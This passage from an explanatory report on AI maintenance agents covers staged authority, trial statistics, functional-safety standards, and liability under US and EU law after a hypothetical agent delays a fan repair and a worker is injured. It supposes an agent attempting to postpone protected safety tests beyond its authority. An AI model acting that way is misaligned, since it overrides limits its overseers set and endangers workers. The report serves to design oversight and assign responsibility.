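| No authority | Draft work orders that nobody carries out | 300 varied drafts contain no dangerous error | Not applicable |
| Low-consequence machines | Create jobs and buy standard parts within a spending cap | Six months without a dangerous error, and alerts are right often enough to justify the repairs | A job names the wrong machine, or the share of correct alerts falls below a set limit |
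| Wider authority | Schedule most jobs, but not postpone protected ones | Not applicable | Any of the above, a missed failure that endangers someone, or an attempt to postpone a protected job |

While the agent has no authority, planners should not see its drafts. If they do, they may follow its suggestions, and the plant can't tell how good their own decisions would have been. During this stage, the plant can also learn what happens to machines that the agent would have repaired. That information becomes scarce once the agent acts. The plant with 1,000 machines would have about 60 failures in three months, or fewer if planners repaired some machines in time. The 40 fans would average about half a failure over the same period, so their owner would also need to test the agent on old alerts.

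A low-consequence machine is one whose failure hurts nobody and costs little, such as a fan with a spare beside it. A machine's price is a poor guide to how serious its failure would be. The exhaust fan may cost the same as the supply fan, but people in the paint booth depend on it. Someone who knows what each machine protects should therefore classify the machines, and the agent should be unable to change the classifications.

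Six months of good performance on small fans is little evidence that the agent will perform well on a hydraulic press, which has different faults, sensors and repairs. A plant can extend the agent's authority one machine type at a time, first repeating the trial without authority for each new type.

The plant should write down the conditions for withdrawing the agent's authority before the release, because a manager who has reported six months of savings may be reluctant to act on an ambiguous incident. The plant should also return the agent to the first stage, at least briefly, when the model version changes, since the earlier trials tested different software. When the plant withdraws authority, it should freeze the agent's open jobs and orders until someone has reviewed them, because cancelling everything at once could leave a failing machine without its part, as with fan 23.

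### What failure-free trials can prove

Suppose the agent completes 300 trials without a dangerous error. If its true error rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^300, which is about 5% at p = 1%. The trials therefore rule out error rates above about 1% with 95% confidence. The true rate may be much lower, but 300 trials are too few to establish that.

The upper limit after n trials without a failure is about 3/n. The table converts this into waiting time for a plant that handles 200 work orders a month.

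| Error rate to rule out | Trials without failure | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1% | 300 | 6 weeks |
| Above 0.1% | 3,000 | 15 months |
| Above 0.001% | 300,000 | 125 years |

An error rate of 1% would mean two dangerous work orders a month. That might be tolerable if lockout and other protection stop nearly all of them from hurting anyone, but not if the agent's decision is the last safeguard. One error in the 300 trials would raise the limit to about 1.6%, and the plant would need about 470 trials in total, with no further errors, to bring it back to 1%. The calculation no longer holds if the plant instead keeps discarding failed series, changing the prompt slightly and starting again until it gets 300 successes.

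The trials also have to resemble actual use. Three hundred alerts caused by one faulty update are closer to a single trial than to 300. A simulator in which sensors never come loose provides no evidence about loose sensors. Even a representative sample may contain too few unusual cases. If 2% of work orders concern newly installed machines, 300 trials will include about six. Six correct results are still consistent with an error rate of up to 39% on those machines.

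Someone must also be able to recognise an error, which takes more evidence than the agent's own summary. If the plant deliberately adds difficult cases, such as dead sensors, it should report those results separately, because they give a poor estimate of the everyday error rate.

By the same arithmetic, ten yearly tests without a fault don't give an agent reason to test the airflow switch less often. They show only that the switch develops fewer than about 0.3 hidden failures a year, and that limit is 15 times the assumed rate of 0.02. A plant would need about 150 years of fault-free operation, added up over many identical switches in similar conditions, to support the lower figure.

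### The state of functional-safety standards

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to a dangerous condition. IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), is the basic standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety functions. More specific standards cover particular industries, such as IEC 62061 for machinery. IEC (2026) published edition 2.2 of that standard in March.

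The published edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. IEC (2026) lists Part 1 (general requirements) and Part 3 (software) of the third edition as still in development, with voting on both closing on 13 November 2026. The 61508 Association expects the new edition in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). The changes to Part 3 include new requirements for regression testing, in which engineers repeat earlier tests after changing the software (IEC, 2026).

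The technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) treats AI according to which of three classes it belongs to. Class I covers AI that engineers can develop and review under existing functional-safety standards. Class II covers AI that can't fully meet those standards, but for which engineers can identify the properties it needs and methods for achieving them. Class III covers AI for which they can't yet do this.

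A draft scope in *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3*, from the British standards body BSI, applies the new edition to class I software. It covers class II software only together with additional requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440, and mentions class III software only in connection with the hardware that runs it. A large language model would be hard to place in class I or II, because engineers can't yet specify and verify its behaviour in the way these classes require.

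TS 22440 is itself unfinished. DIN, the German standards body, lists Part 1, which contains the requirements, as a project in *Artificial intelligence*. In April 2026, ISO/IEC closed the comment period on a draft of Part 3, which contains examples. Until the specification is published, plants can't apply the final version of the requirements that the draft rule for class II refers to.

The specification covers AI inside safety functions, non-AI safety functions that protect a system using AI, and AI that helps engineers design, develop and verify safety functions. The airflow switch fits the second use if an agent runs the booth. An agent that only schedules the switch's tests can triple the accident rate, but it doesn't fit neatly into any of the three uses.

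*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models, Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that an agent's rate of unsafe actions, and whether people can interrupt the agent, could provide evidence for a functional-safety analysis. For a maintenance agent, unsafe actions should include every attempt to postpone a protected test, even if the maintenance system blocked it.

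## Legal duties and liability

Suppose a faulty update makes a prediction model underestimate the failure risk of fan 23, the only failing fan in a plant, and overestimate the risk for 38 healthy fans. The plant's agent postpones fan 23's new bearing by a month and buys 38 special bearings for $30,400, although the plant needs only two a year. Ten days later the old bearing seizes, a blade breaks off, and a piece of it flies through the housing and injures a worker.

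Software can't hold legal duties or pay damages under current law, so any claim has to be against a person or company. The possible defendants here are the employer, the fan's maker, the software supplier and the parts supplier. Workplace and product safety law governs the injury, and contract law governs most of the dispute over the order.

### What the employer owes

In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious harm. OSHA enforces the act and adds detailed standards. Employers have these duties even if they leave scheduling to software.

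OSHA's lockout rule governs how workers carry out a repair, not when. Postponing the bearing job didn't by itself break the rule, because nobody was servicing the fan when it failed. If the agent had sent a technician to the fan, the rule would have applied, and the employer would have needed an energy control procedure, trained workers and a check at least once a year that workers follow the procedure. These duties apply even when an agent creates 40 jobs overnight.

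For the running fan, OSHA would more likely rely on the general duty to remove recognised hazards, or on its machine-guarding rules. It would have to show, among other things, that the employer knew of the danger or could have known with reasonable diligence. If the plant's own data showed fan 23's vibration rising for three weeks, OSHA could argue that a diligent employer would have noticed. The employer could answer that the model had estimated the risk at 1%. It is unclear how much weight courts will give to such a prediction.

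OSHA's process safety rule adds a duty of mechanical integrity when a process holds at least a set amount of a hazardous chemical (1,500 pounds for chlorine). The duty covers pressure vessels, pipes, pumps, relief devices, emergency shutdown systems and controls, including sensors and alarms. If the agent had postponed a repair on a chlorine pump instead of a fan, this rule could apply to the postponement itself. When equipment is outside its acceptable limits, the employer must correct the fault before further use, or correct it in a safe and timely manner while taking other steps to keep the process safe, so an agent that only postpones the repair does not meet the requirement.

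The mechanical-integrity rule also requires inspection frequency to follow the manufacturer's recommendations and good engineering practice, so an agent cannot lengthen the interval just because it predicts a low risk. Each inspection record must name the person who did the inspection. The employer must also make sure that spare parts suit the process, so an ordering agent's choice of a substitute seal is a safety matter.

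In most US states, the injured worker would receive workers' compensation no matter who was at fault, but she usually couldn't sue her employer for damages. She could still sue the fan's maker or the software supplier.

In the EU, a 1989 directive makes employers responsible for workers' safety in every aspect related to the work, even when they bring in outside safety experts. A 2009 directive requires employers to maintain work equipment adequately throughout its working life. Neither directive mentions AI agents, but since using an outside expert doesn't relieve an employer of responsibility, the employer would have a weak case for arguing that using software does.

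### When maintenance software is a safety component

The software supplier's duties in the EU depend partly on whether its software is a safety component. The AI Act of 2024 treats an AI system as high-risk if it meets two conditions. The system must be a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, and the law must require an outside body to assess that product before sale.

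The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) narrowed the definition of a safety component. The term now covers a part of a product or AI system that is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure endangers them. AI that serves only performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation or similar aims unrelated to safety doesn't count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

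A supplier that sells its agent only to reduce downtime would rely on the exclusion, and the worker's lawyer would rely on the exception. The supplier determines the software's intended purpose, but not what happens when it fails. A court might also have to decide whether an agent in the plant's office software is a component of the fan.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, has a stricter definition of a safety component, which the 2026 amendments did not change. Software can qualify, but only if it is meant to fulfil a safety function, its maker sells it separately, its failure endangers people, and the machine can run without it. The table applies both definitions to three kinds of software, and its entries are interpretations, not court rulings.

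| Software | AI Act | Machinery Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that schedules bearing replacements | Probably not a safety component, but the exception leaves room for dispute | No, because it has no safety function |
| Model that stops a fan to protect workers | Yes | Yes, if sold separately |
| Agent that schedules tests of that emergency stop | Disputed | Probably not, because it doesn't perform the stop |

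The 2026 amendments also changed which law sets the requirements for machinery. They moved the Machinery Regulation to a part of the AI Act's product list where most of the act's high-risk requirements no longer apply directly. Instead, the European Commission must write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. In *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, interprets this to mean that a manufacturer won't need two separate assessments of the same machine. This interpretation matches the amendments' stated aim of avoiding overlap.

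Until those requirements apply, the Machinery Regulation has one important AI rule of its own, which requires an independent body to be involved in assessing safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. The regulation's list of definitions doesn't cover the phrase. A model that retrains itself on new fan data would seem to fit, but a supplier could argue that a model trained once and then frozen does not.

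| Date | What starts in the EU |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The 2026 amendments enter into force |
| 9 December 2026 | New liability rules for products first sold or used from this day |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for a list of high-risk uses, including some management of workers |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties for high-risk AI in products, and the deadline for AI requirements in the Machinery Regulation |

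The December 2027 date could apply even to an agent with no safety function. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes software that assigns tasks based on people's individual behaviour or personal traits. An agent that ranks technicians by how fast they worked last month may therefore be high-risk, while one that sends the nearest free technician to fan 23 probably isn't.

European Union law already requires an employer that uses AI to take measures to support its staff's understanding of the AI they work with, though the amended text doesn't require the employer to guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

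### What the fan's maker owes

If the plant bought the fan before 20 January 2027, the 2006 Machinery Directive applies to its design. Where parts could still break up despite precautions, the maker has to mount or guard them so that the machine contains the fragments. The maker's instructions must also state how often the owner has to carry out the inspections and maintenance needed for safety. If the agent did not follow the stated interval for the bearing, the maker has a good defence against the claim that the bearing was unsafe, but it still has to explain why the housing didn't stop the blade.

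A plant that changes a machine can take on the manufacturer's legal duties. Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, this happens if a physical or digital change that the manufacturer didn't foresee creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and the machine then needs certain new protective measures. One such measure is a guard that requires changes to the safety control system. An agent that only moves dates in a calendar doesn't alter the fan. But if the plant lets the agent restart the fan remotely, and that makes such a guard necessary, the plant may have to assess and certify the fan as if it had built it.

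### What the new Product Liability Directive changes

Lawyers disagreed over whether software was a product under the EU's old 1985 product liability rules. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) settles this by defining software as a product. An injured worker has to prove that the software was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the supplier was careless.

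The new rules cover products first sold or used after 8 December 2026. The original text said after 9 December, while the old rules covered products sold before 9 December, so neither would have covered a product first sold on that day. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* closed this gap. An agent first sold in January 2027 comes under the new rules, while a fan sold in 2020 stays under the old ones.

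The directive lets people, but not companies, claim compensation for death, injury and damage to property, except property used exclusively for professional purposes. The worker can therefore claim for her injury, but the plant can't use the directive to recover the price of a wrecked fan or 38 unwanted bearings. The supplier can't use a contract with the plant to limit what it owes the worker.

Two of the directive's rules matter especially for software that changes after the sale:

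- **Updates:** A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. It loses this defence if the defect comes from an update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety, while the product is within its control. In the example, the faulty model update came from the supplier.
- **Software made in-house:** A company that develops a product for its own use counts as a manufacturer. A plant that builds its own agent might therefore face a product claim as well as its duties as an employer, depending on how courts reconcile the directive with national limits on claims against employers.

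The worker must still show that the agent was defective, meaning that it didn't provide the safety people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A model that detects 90% of failures will miss some even when it works as described, and courts have yet to decide whether such a miss is a defect. Her case is stronger if the update cut detection from 90% to 40% and the supplier could have caught the drop by testing. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect, a causal link or both once she shows that they are likely. The supplier can then try to rebut the presumption.

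The supplier also can't reduce what it owes her by showing that the plant was careless too. If several companies are liable under the directive, she can claim the full amount from any of them, and that company can seek a share from the others. The parts supplier would be liable to her only if a bearing it made was defective, and in this case the old bearing simply wore out.

In the United States, state law governs most such claims, and courts have not agreed whether software sold without a machine is a product subject to strict liability. The worker could also argue that the software supplier was negligent, for example by releasing the update without testing it.

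### Who pays for the 38 bearings

An order placed by a software agent is probably binding even if no person saw it. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute adopted by every US state except New York, two companies' software can form a contract without anyone reviewing the terms. The Act calls such software an "electronic agent", but the law treats it as a tool of the company that uses it, not as an employee who can exceed their authority.

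The act's protection against errors is narrow. A person who makes a mistake while dealing with another company's software, such as typing 380 instead of 38, can sometimes cancel if the software gave no chance to correct it. This doesn't help a company whose own software made the mistake. A separate rule covers errors in transmission. If the two companies had agreed on a procedure to detect such errors and only the parts supplier failed to follow it, the plant might escape an order that the procedure would have corrected. But in this case the supplier received exactly the order the agent sent.

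Under the general law of mistake, US courts widely accept that a buyer can cancel an order because of its own serious mistake if the seller had reason to know of the mistake and the buyer didn't bear the risk of it. If a customer with 40 fans orders 3,800 bearings, the order is almost certainly an error, but an order for 38 could be for a planned overhaul.

The United Nations commission on trade law adopted a model law on automated contracting in 2024 (UNCITRAL, 2025). Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, an automated system's action belongs to the company that uses the system, even if the result is unexpected. An optional article stops the other party from relying on an action if the company could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the company didn't expect it.

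The plant would struggle to meet the first condition if it let the agent order without a quantity limit, since faulty updates are a foreseeable risk. The same attribution rule covers changes and cancellations, so if the agent cancels the one bearing fan 23 needs, the supplier can normally treat the cancellation as the plant's own decision. But the model law is a template and has no legal force until a country enacts it.

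The best-known court decision on mistakes by trading software is *Quoine v B2C2*, from Singapore's Court of Appeal in 2020. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017 an oversight cut its software off from outside price data, and a program belonging to the trading firm B2C2 sold ether at about 250 times the market price. B2C2's programmer had set that price as a fallback. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

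The majority sided with B2C2. Since no person had taken part in the trades, the judges looked at what the programmer knew when he wrote the program and up to the time of the trades. He had not set the price to exploit other people's mistakes, so the trades stood. Lord Mance disagreed and would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. He would have let Quoine reverse them.

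If the parts supplier's software accepted the order automatically, the majority's approach would probably leave the plant bound, because nobody programmed that software to profit from errors. Lord Mance's test would give the plant a better chance of escaping the contract if the quantity was absurd. The decision doesn't bind courts outside Singapore, and it concerned programs that always respond to the same input in the same way. A language model may respond to the same input differently, and its developer may never have considered an order for bearings, so a test based on the programmer's state of mind is harder to apply.

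Companies can avoid much of this uncertainty by agreeing on rules in advance. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a working draft of standard terms for businesses, which the European Law Institute has not adopted. A plant could agree with its supplier that any order above five special bearings takes effect only after a named buyer confirms it. Without such a term, the supplier must deliver bearings that match the order by the agreed date, but it has no general duty to ask whether the customer needs them.

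Even if the order is binding, refusing delivery may cost the plant less than $30,400. Under US sales law, a seller that can resell the goods can usually claim only the shortfall in price or its lost profit, plus its extra costs. It can claim the full price mainly for goods it can't resell at a reasonable price, which may include special bearings. The plant's claim against the software supplier depends largely on their contract, which may cap the supplier's liability far below the loss.

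### Records that show what failed

To divide responsibility for an injury, investigators have to find the first step that went wrong and check whether a later step should have caught it.

| Possible failure | Records needed | Finding that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Raw readings, calibration and mounting records, the sensor itself | Its readings disagree with a second measurement |
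| Model | Version, inputs, stated risk, outcomes of similar predictions | Readings were right, but the stated risk was far too low |
| Agent | Instructions, thresholds, every tool call and changed date | Stated risk was above the threshold, but the agent postponed the job |
| Approver | What the screen showed, the time available, the decision | The evidence for the repair was on the screen, but the approver accepted the delay |

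The model is the hardest of these to judge, because fan 23's failure alone proves little. But if the model gave each of 200 machines a 3% risk of failure and 20 failed instead of the expected six, its predictions were badly wrong. Investigators therefore also need its predictions for the other machines, from before and after the update.

Investigators need the exact version of the software that was running at the time of the accident. A supplier may replace a model within months, and a language model may give a different answer when investigators repeat the request. The plant should keep the original inputs and outputs, and require its supplier to preserve old versions after an accident. It should also store failed parts, such as a seized bearing or a broken blade, before the repair crew discards them.

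The stock records matter too. If the plant had no spare, couldn't have got one within ten days, and would have kept the fan running, the postponement made no difference to the accident. The plant would then have to explain why it didn't stop the fan.

The worker may have difficulty getting the records. The European Union's liability directive lets a court order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and presumes a defect if the defendant fails to comply. But if she sues only the software supplier, her employer may hold many of the logs. The employer isn't a party to the case, so she has to rely on national rules to obtain them. She must sue within three years of when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable, and normally within ten years of the product's first sale or use. A plant that deletes its agent's logs after 90 days could destroy the evidence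 long before she files a claim, including evidence that would have cleared its own planner.
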